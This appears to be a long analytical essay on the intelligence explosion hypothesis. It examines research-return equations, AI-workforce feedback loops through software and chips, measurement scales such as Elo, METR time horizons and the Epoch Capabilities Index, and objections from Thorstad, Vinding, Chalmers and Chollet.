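In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have offered far less evidence than it needs. The growth of machine intelligence would have to keep accelerating until machines far surpass human intelligence. Thorstad doubts that it would, citing bottlenecks, physical limits, and work by Bloom and his coauthors on how good ideas become harder to find. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

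This argument from diminishing returns is incomplete. Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that the growing supply of AI labour could outweigh this. In Jones's equation, β measures the diminishing returns, and a positive β prevents acceleration only if it is larger than λ. The chip industry is therefore a poor example for Thorstad, because its return ratio of about 5 would be more than enough for acceleration in a loop of this kind. The whole US economy, with an r of about 0.3, supports his argument much better. Which comparison is more relevant depends on how much AI research resembles the rest of the economy. Epoch AI considers software the closest proxy, and the software estimates fall between these two figures.

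His point about linear gains depends on the unit of measurement. Stockfish's rating has risen by hundreds of points, which looks like steady linear progress. Erdil and his coauthors count every 100 points as a doubling of efficiency, which makes the same progress exponential. Neither unit is more correct in general, but the feedback loop depends on how much research a system can do, and a chess rating is a poor measure of that.

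Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is much stronger. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but no estimate of r justifies that certainty. Most of the ranges include values below 1, and a few years of acceleration would not guarantee the many doublings that a singularity needs. But anyone confident that diminishing returns will prevent acceleration needs to show that r is below 1 for AI research, and the same ranges make that just as hard.

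### More researchers and better researchers

All the estimates of r are based on the effect of adding researchers, spending or tests, but Good's argument was about better designers. Cunningham and his coauthors make the large assumption that people, AI workers and computing power for experiments all combine into a single quantity of research effort. This allows them to apply the historical return on human research to AI.

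A return ratio estimated from growth in the number of researchers may understate what better researchers could do. Two people may spend half their time duplicating each other's work, while one person working twice as fast avoids that duplication. Suppose that λ is 0.5 for extra people and β is 0.625, so that r is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. If making every researcher twice as fast doubled the pace of progress, the exponent for speed would be 1, and the return ratio for faster researchers would be 1.6. The same historical data would then imply that growth would fizzle out if AI supplied more workers but become explosive if it supplied faster ones, as long as experiments could keep up.

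We can estimate r from long records of steady growth, but not λ, so we can't use them to determine how large this difference is. Erdil and his coauthors cite a 2020 review by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at a given time. If that is right, the difference between more researchers and faster ones could easily be large enough to matter.

Differences in quality are harder to handle than differences in speed. One approach is to ask how many extra average researchers would add as much as a slight improvement in everyone's ability. Cunningham and his coauthors do something like this for AI systems. They infer from earlier work that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the system. This conversion is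 rough even for small gains, because the underlying figures come from two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. It could fail altogether for large gains, because there may be discoveries that no number of average physicists would ever make.

A conversion of this kind also leaves β unchanged, which may be wrong. An idea that is hard for people to find might be easy for a mind that can consider an entire research literature at once, so such a mind might still find easy ideas after people had run out of them. But some ideas are hard to find because they require long experiments, which greater intelligence may do little to shorten.

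*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. The most informative experiment Cunningham and his coauthors suggest would randomly assign AI research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. It would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI workers instead of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff. A randomised trial could estimate λ within months. If some teams received more capable AI systems while others received more copies, it could also compare quality with quantity directly. It would reveal much less about β, because ideas become harder to find only as researchers use up the easier ones, which can take years.

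## From technology back to intelligence: tools, chips and copied AI workers

In Jones's equation, A' = δL^λ A^(1−β), the amount of research labour (L) comes from outside. The loop closes only if better technology adds to it. Let θ (theta) be the elasticity of research labour with respect to technology, so that L rises in proportion to A^θ. The growth exponent is then

m = 1 + θλ − β

This is above 1 when θ is larger than β/λ, which equals 1/r. If the return ratio r is 1.2, for example, each doubling of technology has to raise effective research labour by more than 78 per cent. Technology has historically added researchers mostly by supporting a larger population, but it can also make each researcher more effective, and people have long tried to strengthen that effect.

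### Tools that amplify people

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician Ashby (1956) compared amplifying intelligence with the history of mechanical power. People gained that power by building steam engines rather than by breeding stronger labourers. The small effort of working a steam engine's controls releases a much larger force. Ashby wanted a machine that would do the same for intelligence, which he treated as the ability to select a good answer from many possible ones.

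As Krippendorff summarises the design, one part of the machine generates possible courses of action and another tests them against a criterion that people supply. The two parts keep exchanging information until one course of action passes. The designer doesn't need to know what the possibilities are. TIME's *Science* section quoted Ashby as saying that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers".

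The difficulty is finding them. A machine that generates random strings of 20 letters needs about 2 × 10²⁸ attempts to hit one particular string, which would take some 600 billion years at a billion attempts a second. If it can check each letter separately, it needs at most 520 attempts. The amplifier is therefore powerful only where the criterion can measure partial progress. It also does not improve its own design.

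In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described how technology could in turn increase human intelligence. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as parts of one problem-solving system, and proposed improving them together. He wanted to start with the people who design such systems, so that a better text editor, for instance, would help his programmers write the next one. His group later called this bootstrapping. In 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and remote shared editing.

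Engineers design chips on computers, so the chip industry has run a version of the singularity loop for decades, with people still in it. Yet the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling at its old pace. If better computers had made each researcher 18 times as productive, the original number of researchers would have been enough. Better computers did help, but too little to sustain even exponential growth in chip density without more researchers.

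### What IQ scores can show

Technology might also have raised people's own ability. When compared on the same scale, average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many industrial countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic.

Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen as much as IQ scores. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he reported that young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years. On a standard bell curve, a rise of that size makes scores above 150 about 50 times as common. Flynn thought so many brilliant people would produce an unmistakable burst of discovery, but he saw no sign of one. He concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

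Intelligence test scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that Norwegian men's scores on military service tests rose for those born up to about the mid-1970s and then declined. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot explain the pattern.

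These records show that people's surroundings can shift test performance considerably within a generation, in either direction. They don't separate the effect of technology from the effects of schooling, nutrition or practice with puzzles, and they don't show how far the gains carry over to research. We also can't use them to estimate θ, because a score of 110 doesn't mean 10 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. But Norwegian technology kept improving while the scores fell, so technology's effect on human intelligence is a poor candidate for a strong and reliable link. The link is also slow, because the children who benefit need decades to become researchers.

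### When the researchers are software

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this kind of feedback is common in technology. They argue that AI may be able to do more of the work on its next generation than other technologies can. A better chip helps an engineer design the next one, but a sufficiently capable AI system could replace the engineer.

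A person takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and has to teach colleagues whatever she learns. A laboratory that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow, each with everything the original learned. It can also run the copies faster on better hardware, and a more efficient algorithm makes all of them cheaper at once. The usual model of an AI workforce is therefore

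L = C × A

where C is the compute available for running AI researchers and A is efficiency, the research labour that each unit of compute supplies. If a laboratory has 100,000 chips and each runs 20 researchers, it has a workforce of 2 million. Software that halves the compute each one needs raises this to 4 million. Doubling A doubles L, so θ is 1.

Substituting C × A for L in Jones's equation gives

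A' = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth exponent is m = 1 + λ − β, so the threshold for acceleration is again r = 1. Adding compute changes only the constant multiplier. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many chips make research about four times as fast.

The table compares two values of β, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
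|---|---|---|
| Return ratio, r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Growth exponent with AI researchers, m | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| First ten doublings with a fixed human staff | 75 years | 203 years |
| First ten doublings with AI researchers | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| Next ten doublings with AI researchers | 3.7 years | 28 years |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after about 15 years. With β = 0.7, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last. In both cases, efficiency rises much faster if the workforce grows with it than if the staff is fixed. Even with β = 0.7, where the feedback is too weak for acceleration, a growing workforce brings a thousandfold improvement within 14 years instead of two centuries.

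### More copies and better copies

The model assumes that AI can already do all the research. The number of AI workers then grows, but none of them becomes cleverer, so in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI workers could also spend time making AI more intelligent.

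That reasoning depends on AI being able to do every research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption. He objects that measuring research labour with a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

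AI has to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency rises, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks that only people can do limit total output. If only capability rises, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Over the long run, the slower of the two improvements determines whether progress accelerates, so the return ratio for each must exceed 1.

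Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration continues indefinitely in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of them, which suggests that running enough capable workers on a fixed supply of chips could be harder than making them capable. The capability estimate is more speculative, because he extrapolates from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete and assumes a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of task lengths. His model also includes the compute that runs AI workers but not the compute they need for experiments.

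Chan and his coauthors distinguish two kinds of efficiency. Inference efficiency is how little compute a trained model needs to run, so improving it directly increases the number of workers. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to produce a model of a given ability. With a fixed amount of compute, improving it yields a more capable model, and the modeller has to decide how many extra workers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, but call the assumption potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency, and nobody knows whether inference efficiency has similar returns.

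### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought distinguishes three loops that raise L = C × A in different ways. Better software raises A. Better chip designs raise C by increasing the compute each chip supplies, and more production raises C by increasing the number of chips.

| Loop | What a gain requires before it helps research | What limits the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | New code or a newly trained model on existing chips | Compute for experiments, and the best possible use of a given chip |
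| Chip design | Manufacture and installation of the new chips | The capacity of existing factories, and the physics of silicon |
| Chip production | Construction of factories, equipment and power supplies | Building time, energy, materials and money |

The software loop is the fastest. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could perhaps create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But this loop can only improve how existing chips are used. The hardware loops can continue after software has approached the limit of what those chips can do.

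Unlike the other two, chip production by itself gives exponential growth at most. If the technology stays the same, doubling the factories, robots, power stations and AI workers at best doubles the number of new ones made each year. The growth rate keeps rising only if the designs improve too.

Two research loops can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip design, and the number of chips stays fixed. The AI workforce is then proportional to software efficiency times performance per chip. If software has a return ratio of 0.8 and chip design 0.5, doubling the research workforce produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Together these increase the workforce by 1.3 doublings, more than the one doubling that produced them.

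The chip industry's historical return ratio was about 5, but it compares progress with all research spending, which paid for laboratories and equipment as well as people. AI labour working with a fixed set of laboratories would have a lower return, so the combined threshold would be harder to pass than that ratio suggests. Even if the combined total were well above 1, growth could accelerate only as fast as factories could deliver the new chips.

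Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors in which advances in one speed up progress in others. They also add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a mathematical singularity within six years. The timeline is less persuasive than the principle, since six years allows time for only a few generations of chip factories. Still, the result suggests that an estimate of r for software alone could miss much of the feedback.

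### The hundredfold workforce

Chan and his coauthors, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, make two separate claims about the size of an AI workforce. The first is that once AI reaches expert level, a leading company's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The second is that after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would make this workforce a hundred times larger "over months or years".

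The estimate of millions starts from OpenAI's compute, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a person. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

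The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. If they use larger models or need to think for longer, the same chips will support fewer of them. The calculation also counts all the company's compute for running models, including what now serves paying customers. An AI system that uses 500,000 tokens on a day-long task has not necessarily done a day of good research.

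The hundredfold growth would come from running more AI workers on the same chips. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software caused the whole decline, a hundredfold gain would take between eight months and just over two years. Chan and his coauthors acknowledge that better hardware caused part of it, so the gain from software alone would take longer. They compare the hundredfold increase with seven decades of growth in the number of US researchers, though Bloom and his coauthors find that US research effort has risen only 23-fold since the 1930s.

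With λ = 0.6, a hundred times as many workers would make progress only 16 times as fast, if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But producing those workers requires a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which uses up many of the easier ideas. In the worked example, efficiency would then be growing 1.6 times as fast as at the start if β is 0.5. If β is 0.7, it would be growing only 0.6 times as fast, so progress would have slowed despite the larger workforce.

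Chan and colleagues expect acceleration on current estimates. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of software research, and assume that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. With these values, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The increase should be less than twofold, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, progress takes about 37 months to become ten times as fast.

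Chan and his coauthors also acknowledge that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and that they may not hold for a workforce that suddenly becomes thousands of times larger. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and extra copies can't start on a later step until someone finishes the earlier one.

### Vinding's objection

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks this approach exaggerates the role of minds. In his view, individual cognitive ability is only one part of the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and not an overriding one. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever people, but also mines, factories, instruments, fuel and organisations that can coordinate them.

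Vinding's main evidence is human history. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, and may be smaller, yet human technology has become far more powerful. He credits this to cultural development and the accumulation of tools. Because tools help make better tools, he thinks civilisation as a whole has been recursively improving itself for centuries. He expects AI to continue this process at roughly the existing pace, even after machines surpass nearly all human cognitive abilities. He points out that computers have far exceeded people at calculation since about 1950 without causing an intelligence explosion.

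History shows that technology can advance a long way without better brains. It is weaker evidence that many more minds would make little difference, because the number of people also grew thousands of times. Copying AI workers would repeat that growth much faster. These workers would also share tools and build on one another's results, so Vinding's point that no single mind can complete the feedback loop doesn't rule out a very large number of minds completing it together.

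Vinding's comparison with calculators has a similar weakness. A calculator does only arithmetic, so people still have to choose the problem, set it up and interpret the answer, and even infinitely fast arithmetic speeds up research only so far. A system that could do every step would remove that limit. But this reply works only at or near full automation, and Vinding could fairly ask why AI should learn the last few steps as easily as the earlier ones.

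Vinding makes a stronger case about hardware. He argues that the sophistication of existing equipment limits chip making as much as a shortage of good ideas does, and even a brilliant new design needs a factory that can produce it. This is a serious objection to fast chip loops. It applies less to the software loop, because most of the tools there are computers and programs that AI workers can use directly. To rule out a fast software loop as well, Vinding would need to show that software research depends heavily on something the AI workers cannot supply themselves, such as more computing power for experiments.

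## What the model measures as intelligence

In the growth equation A' = kA^m, capability, A, must be a number. People can count chips and AI workers, but intelligence has no agreed unit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad first asks which quantity will accelerate, and settles on the general intelligence of artificial agents. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises two difficulties with that choice. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even an agreed ranking of every AI system would not supply the numbers required for a growth equation.

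The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that learns to play good chess from a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if the second becomes the stronger player. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, usually measure only how skilled a system is.

### Three curves from one record

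Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo rating points a year. A player with a 400-point lead is favored 10 to 1, leaving draws aside. The table compares each version of the program with the original.

| Year | Rating | Odds of beating the original | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

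Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The same games can therefore be described by a rating that rises in a straight line, odds that grow exponentially, or a chance of winning that levels off along a logistic curve.

The growth exponent also depends on the scale. In the chess example, m is 0 for the rating and 1 for the odds. A change of scale can turn a falling growth rate into a rising one. With m = 0.5 and k = 0.1, capability A rises from 1 to 4 in twenty years, while its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to 5. B = e^A is an equally correct measure of the same progress. Its growth rate equals the yearly gain in A, which rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so B goes from growing 10 per cent a year to growing 20 per cent.

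A finite-time singularity is harder to get rid of. If B is the natural logarithm of A, then B' = A'/A, which works out as

B' = ke^((m−1)B)

When m is 1, A grows exponentially and B rises by the same amount every year. When m is 1.5 and k is 0.1, A becomes infinite in year 20. Its logarithm is only 1.4 in year 10, 6 in year 19 and about 15 four days before the end, but the logarithm becomes infinite on the same date as A. Ord reasons that when a quantity passes every finite level, its logarithm must do so too. The logarithm of the logarithm also becomes infinite on that date.

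His result applies only to claims about an infinity, which hardly anyone expects to see. People usually argue about a finite stretch of progress, such as whether each of the next ten doublings will take less time than the last, and the answer can depend on the choice of scale. The date a particular system appears and the time a particular piece of research takes do not depend on the scale.

### An infinity that means 100 per cent

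Some pairs of measures differ by more than a logarithm. Ord's example compares the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake, with reliability, the percentage of attempts that succeed. Suppose an AI system starts with 10 failures per 1,000 hours of work, and its developers reduce that number by two each year.

| Year | Failures per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | One-hour tasks completed without failure | Length of task completed half the time |
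|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 hours | 99.0% | 69 hours |
| 1 | 8 | 125 hours | 99.2% | 87 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 167 hours | 99.4% | 116 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 250 hours | 99.6% | 173 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 500 hours | 99.8% | 347 hours |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite | 100% | Infinite |

The mean time between failures grows by 25 per cent in the first year, then by 33, 50 and 100 per cent. This happens without any feedback, because the failure rate drops by the same amount every year and the mean time is one divided by that rate. If the failure rate falls smoothly, the mean time obeys A' = kA² exactly. Anyone who fitted the growth equation to the third column would therefore infer strong feedback and predict a singularity in year 5. The mean time would become infinite that year, but only because the program would make no mistakes on one kind of task.

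Ord borrows a distinction from the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained two infinities, one at the centre and one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained in any coordinates. An infinite time between failures is like the infinity at the horizon, because it disappears when we measure reliability instead.

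### METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The last column of the table resembles a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives them computer tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the success rate at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

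Ord sees the horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures. If the horizon became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, whatever their length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. He also points out that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so its growth is unlikely to bring the rapid fall in generation time that a singularity would require.

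An accelerating time horizon would be good evidence that AI can work for longer without going wrong, which matters to a laboratory that wants to give AI whole projects. But steadily reducing errors can also make the horizon accelerate, so the acceleration alone cannot show that AI is speeding up its own development.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks that gives each AI system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. Each additional point of capability multiplies a system's ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, much as each Elo point multiplies the odds of winning a chess game. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale, and a steady rise in scores can represent exponential growth in another quantity.

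Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a gain of ten points makes a system 22,000 times as capable. That figure need not be taken literally, because rescaling the index would not change whether research accelerates. The researchers estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If capability were instead the exponential of a tenth of the index, the same gain in efficiency would raise it by only 0.65 per cent. But each 1 per cent gain in capability would then represent ten times as many points and add ten times as much research effort, so the two changes cancel when the elasticities are multiplied. Acceleration therefore depends on how much an improvement in algorithms speeds up the search for further improvements, which we can in principle measure without any unit of intelligence.

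A faster rise in the ECI would be better evidence of general progress than a longer time horizon, because it would show that scores were improving faster on many kinds of test. It would not identify the cause, though. The index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so companies could make it accelerate by buying chips at a faster rate, without any help from AI researchers. The ECI also needs a constant supply of harder tests, because a perfect score does not show how far a system's ability exceeds what the test requires.

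### Counting workers instead

Growth models that use A for efficiency avoid these problems because AI workers can be counted. But these models describe growth in machine labour, which bears on intelligence only if the additional workers make AI more intelligent or if enough labour can substitute for intelligence.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers argues that speed could substitute for better algorithms to a great extent. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its algorithms were no better than the human brain's, he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. To match it, a team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times as fast as people do, since that is the number of seconds in five years. The example is persuasive for the theoretical part of the work.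 But the Manhattan Project also built reactors and uranium plants, and thinking faster would not make it possible to build those in a second.

### Chalmers's proportionality assumption

Chalmers's 2010 argument needs a scale of intelligence because, on his proportionality thesis, gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. He concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure.

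Suppose a series of machines scores 100, 110, 121 and 133 on an intelligence scale, each 10 per cent higher than its designer. If intelligence is instead measured by the base-10 logarithm of these scores, the gains are 2.07, 2.03 and 1.99 per cent, so they are no longer proportionate. A later machine that scores 10,000 is 100 times as intelligent as the first machine on the original scale, but only twice as intelligent on the logarithmic scale.

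Chalmers would allow only measures that match our intuitions well enough for a high score to count as superintelligence. This excludes some perverse scales, but we can rarely put a number on intelligence by intuition. Most people would agree that Einstein was a more intelligent physicist than most of his colleagues, but few would have any idea whether he was 1.1 times or three times as intelligent.

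His other solution is to remove intelligence from the argument. The argument then needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. A system with more G must be able to create systems with proportionately more G. H can rise much less than G, as long as a large enough rise in G eventually produces a given rise in H. Suppose H rises a hundredfold when G rises a thousandfold. If each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, H takes 73 generations to rise a hundredfold, while G takes 49.

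This version is better because it separates two questions that the word "intelligence" covers: whether an ability (G) can improve itself, and whether anything else (H) improves with it. It still needs a scale for G, though programming ability is easier to test than intelligence. Chalmers also allows H to have little to do with design. For example, a better designer may be no happier but could perhaps create happier systems.

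His main evidence for proportionality is that small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. He suggests that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing also built on the work of earlier logicians and engineers, and one case cannot show how the effect of the next gain in ability would compare with that of the last.

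A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered an argument that has the same form as Good's and tests the assumption well. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, because teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit them. Designing AI may differ in both respects, but that claim needs its own evidence.

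The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another doubt, that any measure people devise will be too centred on human abilities. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. That is true, but it doesn't make the explosion more likely, because the feedback loop depends on design ability whether or not people value it. Chalmers was slightly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the case for a singularity may largely depend on it.

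### Chollet's objection

In his summary of his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a property of a mind, and thinks our environment, rather than our brain, currently limits it. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, and a score for the brain alone could not determine the speed of progress.

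Chollet argued that general intelligence cannot exist, because of a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky disputes this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argues that the theorem counts every conceivable problem equally, including those with no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

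He illustrates this with methods of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This rule starts at 50 per cent and reaches 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. It can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than the first method. A person is more general still and would soon notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would keep giving each a chance of about a half.

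The example shows that one system can be more general than another in any world with patterns, which is enough to answer the theorem. However, it only ranks systems. A growth equation also needs the size of the difference, and the example doesn't show whether a person is twice or a thousand times as general as Laplace's rule.

Chollet also pointed out that children who grow up without human contact fail to develop normal language, and doubted that a human brain could control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies that human ancestors always grew up among people and in human bodies, so natural selection did not prepare the brain for anything else. He argues that a designer could solve problems that never arose during human evolution. His best example is the board game Go, which people learn from a huge store of past games and from stronger players. The program AlphaGo also started from records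 of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero played far better than the best people after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games.

Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and every game has a clear result. AlphaGo Zero learned without human culture, but it had a perfect simulation of its environment. A drug researcher has no comparable simulation of a patient, so Chollet's point about the environment is much stronger for drug research.

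Chalmers has a simpler answer to similar objections, including Heylighen's about embodiment. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, developers can give AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Today's language models also learn from an enormous written record of human culture. This is a good reply to the claim that AI must lack what makes people intelligent. But it implies that the system that improves includes more than a mind, and some of its parts, such as robots and laboratories, may improve much more slowly than software.

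### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI rapidly gets better at improving AI, it may not get better at everything else. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle and gave the example of programming ability that grows explosively without much improvement in solving scientific or social problems. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their growth model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities help to improve the algorithms further.

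Whether broad capability accelerates along with algorithmic efficiency depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to it. Suppose efficiency accelerates, following the growth equation with m = 1.2. At first, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.5 per cent to broad capability, but this elasticity falls by 0.3 per cent with every further 1 per cent gain. Cunningham and his coauthors call this change in the elasticity a superelasticity, and show that broad capability accelerates only if m plus the superelasticity exceeds 1. Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so broad capability does not accelerate.

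Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is growing only half as fast as at the start. By then broad capability has risen 4.3-fold, and it never exceeds 5.3 times its starting level, even though efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. An economist who looked only at output would see AI progress slowing throughout.

Cunningham and his coauthors consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, since a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster. AI might therefore solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier work where results take months to judge. A shortage of suitable data could hold back broad capabilities in particular.

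Their best guess, though, is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence about broad capabilities. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that people can grade, where narrow progress should be fastest. If AI were falling behind at work that is hard to grade, the ECI could easily fail to show it.

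They acknowledge that dividing capability into two kinds is also a strong simplification. A system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost any kind of work. If such a discovery stopped the elasticity in the example from falling, broad capability would start to accelerate too.

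## Bottlenecks and opposing feedback

A shortage of data is one example of a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow. Suppose research needs thinking (a) and experiments (b), and its output is

1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If AI then supplies ten times as much thinking while experiments stay at 1, output rises only to 1.8. As thinking grows without limit, the term 0.5/a shrinks toward zero and output approaches but never exceeds 2. Amdahl's law in computing uses the same arithmetic. If half of a program can't run any faster, speeding up the other half can at most halve the total running time.

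The feedback weakens long before output reaches its limit. At the start, 1 per cent more thinking adds 0.5 per cent to output. When a is 10 it adds 0.09 per cent, and when a is 100 it adds 0.01 per cent. The elasticities along a loop multiply, so one weakening link can take the loop from well above the threshold for acceleration to well below it, even if every other link stays as strong as before.

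How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory would raise its ratio of thinking to experiments if thinking became 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments. The elasticity in the formula above is 0.5. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows output for three elasticities, with b fixed at 1.

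| Thinking (a) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

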